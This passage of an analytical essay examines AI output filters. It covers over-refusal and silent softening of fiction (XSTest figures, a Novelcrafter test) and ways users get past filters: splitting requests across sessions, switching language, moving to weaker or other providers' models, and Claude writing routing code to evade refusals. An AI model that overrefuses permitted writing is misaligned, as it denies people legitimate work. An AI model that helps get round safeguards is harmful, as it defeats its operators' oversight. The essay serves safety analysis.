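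Length also multiplies small error rates. If a filter wrongly stops a share *f* of replies, and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a story of *n* replies at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For a role-play of 200 replies, this is about 10% when *f* is 0.05%, the share of exchanges Anthropic's production system flagged in its trials. It rises to about 55% when *f* is 0.4%. As in the chemistry class, errors would cluster by topic, so a war novel would probably be wrongly flagged more often than a village romance. An error rate that looks negligible per message may still matter to someone writing a book.

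### The measured costs

No one appears to have published a false positive rate for an output classifier on fiction alone. The closest evidence comes from tests that include some fictional or figurative items and from tests of chatbots without a separate filter.

#### XSTest and XSTest-Response

*XSTest* has 250 harmless questions of ten types, 25 of each. Three types matter here: figures of speech, such as making someone explode with laughter; violent acts in a safe setting, such as a film or a video game; and private details of fictional characters. The table gives the percentage of questions that each chatbot refused fully or in part in 2023.

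| Type of question | Llama 2 with its original system prompt | Llama 2 without it | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 12 full, 68 partial | 4 full, 32 partial | none |
| Safe settings | 96 full, 4 partial | 60 full, 12 partial | 4 partial |
| Fictional characters' privacy | 44 full, 36 partial | 16 full, 28 partial | 52 full, 4 partial |
| All ten types | 38 full, 21.6 partial | 14 full, 15.6 partial | 6.4 full, 2 partial |

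With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully or partly refused every question about a safe setting. Its refusals usually acknowledged the setting. A version of Mistral with a safety prompt told a film director that blowing up a fake hospital in a film was not ethical or appropriate.

*XSTest* attributes such refusals to models reacting to particular words. GPT-4's mistakes suggest a different weakness. It handled figures of speech correctly, but 13 of its 16 full refusals concerned the privacy of fictional characters such as James Bond. It had learned a rule about personal data and sometimes applied it to imaginary people.

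These chatbots are long out of date, and the items are single questions about fiction, not requests for scenes. A later test set, XSTest-Response, is closer to an output classifier's job because it contains 446 answers to XSTest's questions, each labeled as harmful or harmless. About 368 are harmless. Lenin and colleagues report that their corrective training cut HaloGuard 2.0's false positive rate on this set from 14.1% to 5.4%, or from about 52 false alarms to 20. The share of harmful answers it missed also fell, from 14.1% to 6.4%.

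That is real progress on text that sounds dangerous but isn't, though the team used mistakes on this same set to design the corrective data. WildGuard, an older and larger guard that judges finished answers, still has a higher F1 on the set, at 94.7 compared with 85.4 for HaloGuard 2.0. The 5.4% rate also doesn't measure how often the guard would interrupt a novelist. The set's questions were written to provoke false alarms, which should raise the rate, but if the answers match the questions, the set contains few long scenes, which may lower it. Lenin and colleagues give no separate figure for the fictional items.

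#### Filters and models that spoil stories

*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, contains the clearest recent case of fiction blocked by a filter meant for harmful information. Claude Fable 5 repeatedly blocked four of the benchmark's creative prompts as "violative cyber content", though all four were harmless according to the paper. An OpenAI image model also refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Four prompts are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that separating the two harms in theory doesn't protect writers if the classifier for one of them is inaccurate.

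Writers probably lose more to a model's own caution than to filters. *NSFW Model Testing Details* reports a June 2026 test by Novelcrafter, a company that sells writing software. Novelcrafter built a small novel for each kind of difficult content and asked seven models to write scenes from it, without wording meant to bypass their limits. The counts below come from its published ratings.

| Scene | Wrote it | Needed guidance | Softened or skipped it | Refused or blocked |
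|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse by a partner, mild | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bigotry, mild | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bigotry, severe | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Bullying, mild | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Bullying, moderate | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Violence, moderate | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Sexual content, mild | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sexual content, moderate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total of 56** | **19** | **17** | **19** | **1** |

Only one of the 56 attempts ended in a refusal or a block, but 19 produced a scene that avoided what the writer had asked for. A count of refusals would have missed nearly all of this. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of language models in creative writing, names some of these behaviors. *Tone policing* means softening intense or negative expression, and *moralizing* means adding unrequested moral lessons.

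The test is small, and a different scene might have changed many of the ratings. It also covers only depiction. None of the scenes required a working method, so the results don't show how much a filter for dangerous information would harm fiction.

A larger study, *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), had chatbots play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons to villains. Language models scored each performance by starting at 5, deducting points for out-of-character behaviour and adding a small bonus for longer dialogue. The average was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop therefore comes between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who put themselves first but aren't malicious.

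In one scene, a cunning queen tries to manipulate a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with physical threats, which made it worse fiction and more violent. Yi and colleagues think safety training penalises deception more heavily than plain aggression.

Their evidence that safety training caused the drop is weaker than their evidence that the drop exists. They didn't compare the same model before and after such training, so villains may simply be harder to write. The two worst villain portrayals came from Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, not from the Claude models that the study singles out as strongly aligned. Villains described as loyal also lost more points (3.74) than those described as cruel (3.33), which is hard to explain if the models are avoiding cruelty.

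*The Rise of Darkness* (2025) tested cause and effect more directly by training copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on role-play data in which villains' lines made up between 0% and 50%. As the share rose, the models played their roles better and their safety scores fell. Some of that fall may only reflect the models speaking in character as villains. But if less cautious models do play villains better, writers have a reason to want a good output filter, because an operator could let the model play a convincing poisoner and rely on the filter to block the recipe for the poison.

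### What a filter can do besides stopping

A filter outputs a score, and the application acts on it. Lenin and colleagues mention three options: stopping the answer, replacing the rest of it with a safe completion, or letting it finish and sending it for review.

Stopping the answer partway is the simplest option and gives the operator the most certainty, but if the alarm is false, the writer loses the rest of the scene. Letting the answer finish is reasonable when it is unclear whether a depiction is acceptable, because a person can judge the whole scene later. It makes no sense for weapons instructions, because the user already has them by the time anyone reviews the case.

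A filter could preserve the rest of a story by removing only the operational passage. For example, a scene could follow a chemist into the laboratory, skip the method, and resume as she washes her hands. The filter would need to find both the start and the end of the passage. HaloGuard 2.0 never learns to find the end, because its training labels mark everything after the onset as unsafe, including any harmless prose that follows. To make clean cuts, a developer would have to label both ends of each harmful passage in long stories, and the system would have to hold back text while it looked for the end. A badly placed cut can also leave useful steps of the method in the text before or after it.

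Continuing the scene in less detail avoids the gap. The system discards the flagged passage and has the chatbot, or a fallback model, write it again without the method. In OpenAI's example of this approach for depiction, a user asks for an explicit story about two people on a train. The model should say that it can't write explicit content, then write a story that is steamy but not graphic. The second version of a laboratory scene can keep the tiredness and fear but leave out the quantities. The filter has to check the new version too, because a rewrite can repeat the steps in other words.

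Rewriting a passage without telling the writer would be the same silent softening that Novelcrafter recorded, so the writer needs an explanation. Older chatbots were bad at giving one. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, 72% of 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o were identical, consisting of an apology and a statement that it couldn't assist. Newer models varied their refusals more and gave reasons. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) asked 22 creative writers to react to refusals that differed in reasons, tone and whether the chatbot refused at once or asked a question first. The refused requests were innocuous, and the study aimed to find out whether refusal can help people write, so it concerns manner more than safety. But it treats the wording of a refusal as a design choice, which people who build filters mostly don't.

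An explanation can also help an attacker, who learns what triggered the filter. OpenAI's rule for text that a model omits for legal reasons suggests how much to reveal. The model must state what type of information it removed and why, without disclosing the information itself. Under a similar rule, the system would tell the writer of the laboratory scene that it had left out working steps for a restricted chemical and that the scene could go on without them. If she had made up nonsense steps, the filter would still be wrong to remove them, but she would lose a paragraph instead of a chapter.

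## What output filtering cannot catch

Even a filter that never interrupted a harmless lesson or story would let some harm through, because filtering output works only under these conditions:

1. The harm lies within one answer or conversation.
2. The answer is in a form the classifier can read.
3. The classifier knows the subject and the language well enough to recognise the harm.
4. The system acts before the user has the useful part.
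5. The filter stands in the path of every answer.

All five sometimes fail. A better classifier would help with some of these failures, but not those where the filter classified every answer correctly or never received the answer.

### Harm that no single answer contains

Suppose the user who says she teaches chemistry never asks for a procedure. Over a month she asks dozens of ordinary questions, each in a new conversation, and a real teacher might need any of the answers. If the answers add up to a usable plan, the filter was still correct to allow each one, because each was harmless on its own.

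Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including by a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work so that no single session revealed it. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

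In another case, a procurement manager in Russia had Claude draft price enquiries and tender documents for goods that probably went to government and defence customers. Anthropic says such work is particularly hard to identify because each request looks routine.

Role-play can hide harm in the same way. A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and had Claude play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception was not visible in any exchange. A flirtatious message from an invented character is harmless unless the recipient thinks the character is real, which makes it part of a fraud. Ignoring the fictional framing can reveal a recipe hidden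 in a story, but it would not reveal this kind of deception.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters can in general do little about harmful requests that are split into parts. A harmful text consists of parts and a structure that joins them. If each part is permissible and the user gets the parts in separate conversations, the filter never receives the whole text.

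The paper acknowledges that dividing the work requires the user to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Beginners often lack that knowledge, though they may be able to get some of it from the chatbot. The method therefore suits people like the rocket builders, who already had expertise and hardware.

#### Concealed purposes in biology

The five biology cases in Anthropic's report involve working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on how relatives of the smallpox virus disable the immune system. The classifiers let the application through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

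Two other researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, mostly with therapeutic aims. One of them told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and the viral proteins vague in progress reports. The classifiers hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifiers to stop novices from obtaining known weapons, and these projects involved novel compounds. It concludes that in technical fields with both good and bad uses, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

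Judging an answer by its substance works for a school lesson because a general explanation adds little to what anyone could do. It fails when an answer adds a lot and that addition would be equally useful for making a cure or a weapon. The operator then has to block both uses, allow both, or find out who is asking.

Outsiders can't check these reports because Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions, countries and most of the agents involved. The cases also don't show how often concealed purposes are harmful. Anthropic closed the toxin researchers' accounts because they were using Claude from places where it isn't offered, which is much easier to establish than a user's purpose.

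#### What account-level detection adds

Account-level detection can use evidence that no answer contains, such as the institution behind a project or signs that one operator controls many accounts.

A filter can provide the first clue for a wider investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for making a virus more transmissible. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute, which led the company to investigate further. It found a platform that the classifier alone could not have uncovered, which gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the service isn't available.

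The company closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Some of the platform's traffic also went through a service that stores no content, which leaves investigators little to review afterwards. Such services protect honest customers' privacy, so a provider can't simply abolish them.

A user's institutional affiliation can also mislead. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Treating affiliation as proof of bad intent would have been wrong in most of those cases, just as it would be wrong to infer bad intent from the number of flags a chemistry teacher triggers.

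The company now argues that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense now at the Council on Strategic Risks, also called for limiting such tools to trusted researchers. This arrangement is tolerable for teachers and novelists if the restricted material really is advanced, but it would be a bad one if the operator used it to justify keeping school biology blocked.

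### Answers the classifier can't judge

A user may get a chatbot to disguise its answer so that the classifier doesn't recognise the content, but this tends to make the answer worse, as Anthropic found with some jailbreaks.

Changing the language can weaken a filter even when the request is not disguised. Lenin and colleagues report that the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 misses 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

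An average can easily hide this gap. If 95% of harmful answers were in English and 5% in Hindi, the overall miss rate would be

0.95 × 4.6% + 0.05 × 22.2% ≈ 5.5%,

which looks hardly worse than the English figure. But someone who wants a harmful answer can choose the language and translate the result. The miss rate that matters for him is the one in the guard's weakest language, provided that the chatbot still writes that language well. Meanwhile a school that teaches in Hindi gets less protection than one that teaches in English.

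The two miss rates don't show what causes the gap. The guard may be worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones in Hindi, or its threshold may suit English better. If the threshold is the problem, a separate one for Hindi would catch more harmful answers but also cause more false alarms.

A classifier that can't interpret advanced chemistry blocks harmless questions about it, and could miss a harmful answer written in unfamiliar terms for the same reason. Classifiers are usually smaller than the chatbots they protect, so the gap in expertise between them may widen as chatbots improve.

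Some harm is hard to recognise even for a reader who understands every sentence. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give the example of a complex business plan that would cause harm if a company followed it, because it cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client.

One possible solution is to make the guard as capable as the chatbot. Ball and colleagues object that an operator with such a guard could use it in place of the chatbot, and would also have to find a way to make the guard itself trustworthy. This objection is strong if the operator distrusts the chatbot altogether, but weaker for the companies discussed here, which mostly worry about users who manipulate a generally well-behaved model. A second copy of the same model, trained for one narrow judgment, can still catch answers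 that the first should not have written.

### Text the user sees before the stop

A streaming filter can recognise a harmful answer but stop it too late. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system stopped 117 answers too late and failed to block another 330 attempts. Counting the late stops would raise the number of failures by about a third if all 330 unblocked attempts produced harmful answers, and by more if some did not.

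The usual remedy is a buffer. The system holds back the latest stretch of text and displays each token only after the classifier has checked a certain number of later ones. If the classifier reacts *d* tokens after the onset and the buffer holds *b* tokens, the user sees

max(0, d − b)

harmful tokens. Suppose a procedure begins in the middle of a chemistry lesson and the classifier reacts 30 tokens later. Without a buffer, the user gets 30 tokens of the procedure. A buffer of 16 tokens reduces this to 14, and a buffer of 32 reduces it to none.

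The buffer delays answers for every user, including those who ask harmless questions. Anthropic lists a quick first word and continuous streaming among the requirements for a practical system. In its sample of 1,000 exchanges from ordinary traffic, answers averaged about 607 tokens. At a hypothetical speed of 50 tokens a second, holding back an entire average answer would keep the user waiting about 12 seconds. A 32-token buffer would delay the first word by about two thirds of a second, after which the text would appear at its normal pace.

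Based on these numbers, a short buffer seems worth the delay for the most dangerous subjects. An operator can also spare most users the delay by pausing the text only when a fast first check flags a possible problem, as OpenAI does with its probes. But a buffer helps only if the classifier reacts before the buffered text is released. When a story reveals a chemical procedure gradually through dialogue, a classifier may need a page of text to recognise it, which is more than a short buffer holds. The useful part can also be short, since an expert stuck on one step may need only a sentence and can stop reading there.

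### Answers that never pass through the filter

In Anthropic's first bounty programme, a software fault let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged a response, which is roughly a paragraph and enough for a complete short answer. A test of the classifier's accuracy on stored answers would have recorded a success, because the fault was outside the classifier. Anthropic concluded that testers need to attack the deployed system as well as the classifier.

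A company may also filter some of its models more heavily than others. Anthropic's report describes a researcher who sent thousands of messages over several weeks about experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The biology classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class and have looser safeguards.

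An output filter cannot catch requests that users send to another provider. After the platform for life scientists returned, its operator changed the software to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. A test in the software failed if a request that Claude would normally reject was still sent to Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the operator described as a fix for excessive refusals. That description was a framing too, like a lesson or a story, and code that chooses between models contained nothing for a biology output filter to flag.

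An operator cannot filter the output of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, when a user runs it on his own computer. An output classifier is a separate program that the user can leave out, and a probe is no harder to omit. Such a user faces only whatever refusal training the model has, and nobody monitors his account. A developer of weapons-targeting software in Anthropic's report already ran a model on its own network alongside Claude.

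Copying creates more unfiltered models. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission, a practice called *distillation*. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copies. According to Anthropic's research, a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges hardly touch on those subjects. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, so independent confirmation would be valuable. If Anthropic is right, a filter could correctly pass millions of harmless answers that together help someone build a dangerous model.

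How much a filter protects the public depends on how capable the best unfiltered model is. If a chatbot far surpasses every unfiltered model, its filter withholds help that people can't get elsewhere. If an open-weight model of similar ability exists, the filter mainly keeps the operator's own product from doing harm. An operator can still reasonably want that, especially if it serves schools.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

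Two theoretical papers contain proofs that perfect filtering is impossible under certain conditions. Glukhov and colleagues represent a filter as a function *f* and the permitted texts as a set *P*. The filter returns a permitted text unchanged and replaces anything else with a permitted text, such as a refusal:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise f(x) = x′, where x′ is in P.

The paper's argument about computer programs uses Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can decide, for every program a chatbot might write, whether it is malicious. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and the paper concedes that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines or to answers of limited length. Filters can still judge many actual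 programs correctly. The theorem also has little bearing on a chemistry lesson, because a lesson isn't a program.

Another of their proofs does cover answers of limited length. It makes these assumptions:

- The chatbot can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule that the user describes.
- The user may know how to reverse the rule, and the filter doesn't know which rule, if any, the chatbot applied.
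- A rewritten version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the reader can recover the original.

For any permitted text *a* and any forbidden text *b*, some reversible rule turns *b* into *a*. A reader who knows the rule could recover *b* from *a*, so the filter has to forbid *a* too. The same is true of every other permitted text, so a filter that forbids any text must forbid all text.

The logic is sound, but the proof requires a filter to forbid any text that could stand for something harmful. Such a filter would have to forbid a bread recipe, since two people could have agreed on a secret meaning for it. A real filter estimates how likely harm is and can let the recipe through. Glukhov and colleagues also admit that attackers usually don't know which outputs the filter permits, so they have to rely on a general-purpose rule for rewriting text. The rewritten text often looks strange,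 and an operator can choose to block text that the classifier can't read.

The result also applies only to filters that judge the output alone. According to the paper, the strict version doesn't cover methods that use both the request and the answer, and the paper doesn't address methods that read the model's internal activations. The exchange classifiers and probes of 2026 use these methods, but they can still miss harm split across conversations, which doesn't depend on a disguise.

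Ball and colleagues base their argument on *time-lock puzzles*, cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. If such puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, then for every language model *M* there is another model *M′* and a definition of harm such that *M′* gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from *M*'s answers. This holds even for a filter that does more computation than the model.

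The theorem establishes that such a model exists, but not that any chatbot in use resembles it. It also uses a definition of harm constructed for the proof, which neither the model nor the filter can access. Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to identify. A plain recipe for a restricted chemical inside a short story comes close to that easy case, at least for a classifier that can recognize the chemistry. The business plan with hidden consequences is much closer to the case in the theorem.

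The paper defends its artificial construction by pointing out that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. People had regarded a flaw in Ethereum programs as a theoretical curiosity until attackers used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason to take the proof seriously as a warning, especially about future models that might try to deceive their overseers. However, the proof does not estimate how many harmful answers a filter misses today.

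The paper's main theorem is that, for some models, an input filter that has to run much faster than the model it protects can't distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones. For requests framed as lessons or fiction, this is an argument for output filters, because the answer may be plainly harmful even when nothing in the request is.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that a safe system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. Their proofs support the narrower claim that no external filter can guarantee safety for every model and every kind of harm. An operator who accepts that claim should keep training the chatbot to refuse and should plan for what to do when the filter misses harmful output. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of security, where people routinely control access and monitor users to manage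 risks they can't eliminate. Neither paper gives a reason to remove a filter that works most of the time.

### What an imperfect filter is worth

A filter can reduce harm without stopping every attempt. The bird flu researcher got help from Claude, but only from models that Anthropic considers incapable of expert biology. Anthropic estimates that this help was mainly clerical, though it was assessing its own models. The researcher might have done the work anyway, but the filter kept them away from the stronger models. The bounty programmes also suggest that filters make attacks much more laborious.

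The advantage could be far greater for long projects. In Anthropic's model of a 50-step project, the filter lowers the average chance of success at each step from 95% to 77%. The chance of finishing falls by a factor of

(0.95 / 0.77)⁵⁰ ≈ 36,000,

but almost all of that factor depends on the assumption that steps are independent.

The table keeps the model's chances for a single step and changes only how the steps relate to each other. Those chances are 95% with a fully detailed answer, which the guarded chatbot gives 60% of the time, and 50% with a half-detailed one. All the scenarios except the one in the first row are invented.

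| Assumption about the 50 steps | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is independent, with one attempt each | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |
| Exactly 30 steps get full detail and 20 get half | 7.7% | 0.00002% | 376,000-fold |
| As in the first row, but with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a method that gets full detail on every step | 7.7% | 0.008% | 970-fold |
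| The user can retry each failed step once, using the same answer | 88% | 0.5% | 190-fold |
| The user can retry each failed step once, with a new answer | 88% | 6.6% | 13-fold |
| Either all the answers have full detail (60%) or all have half (40%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | less than 2-fold |

In the last row, the average chance of success per step is still 77%, but the filter hardly helps. A user can reuse a method that worked on one question, so success on one step makes success on the others more likely. A universal jailbreak is the extreme case. As the third row shows, even a small chance of finding one adds more to the user's chance of finishing the project than all other routes combined. For long projects, operators should therefore prioritize finding and closing universal jailbreaks over slightly lowering the average miss rate.

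Anthropic concedes that retries are also realistic. The table assumes that the user notices each failure. That is plausible if a mixture visibly fails to react, but much less plausible if a mistake only shows at the end.

Dependence between steps can also make the filter more effective. In the second row, the 20 hardest questions never get a fully detailed answer, so no user can get fully detailed answers to every question. Questions in the bounty programme varied widely in difficulty, which suggests that real projects have such bottlenecks. If the filter reliably blocks help with one step, that could stop a project, unless the user can learn the step from a textbook or a colleague.

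An unfiltered alternative limits the benefit further. Suppose an open-weight model gave a 90% chance of success at each step. Someone who used it for the whole project would have a 0.9⁵⁰ chance of finishing, or about 0.5%, far better than his chance with the guarded chatbot. Even a perfect filter could then reduce his chance of success only from 7.7% to 0.5%, about 15-fold.

The model leaves out one advantage of a filter, which is that repeated attempts can expose the user. If each blocked request had an independent 2% chance of getting the user's account closed, the chance of closure would be 64% after 50 blocked requests and 87% after 100. Retrying improves the chance of completing each step but increases the risk of detection. How much this deters users depends on what they would lose if their account were closed. A person with one account and a real name could lose access for good, whereas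 the operator of the life-science platform lost a few days.
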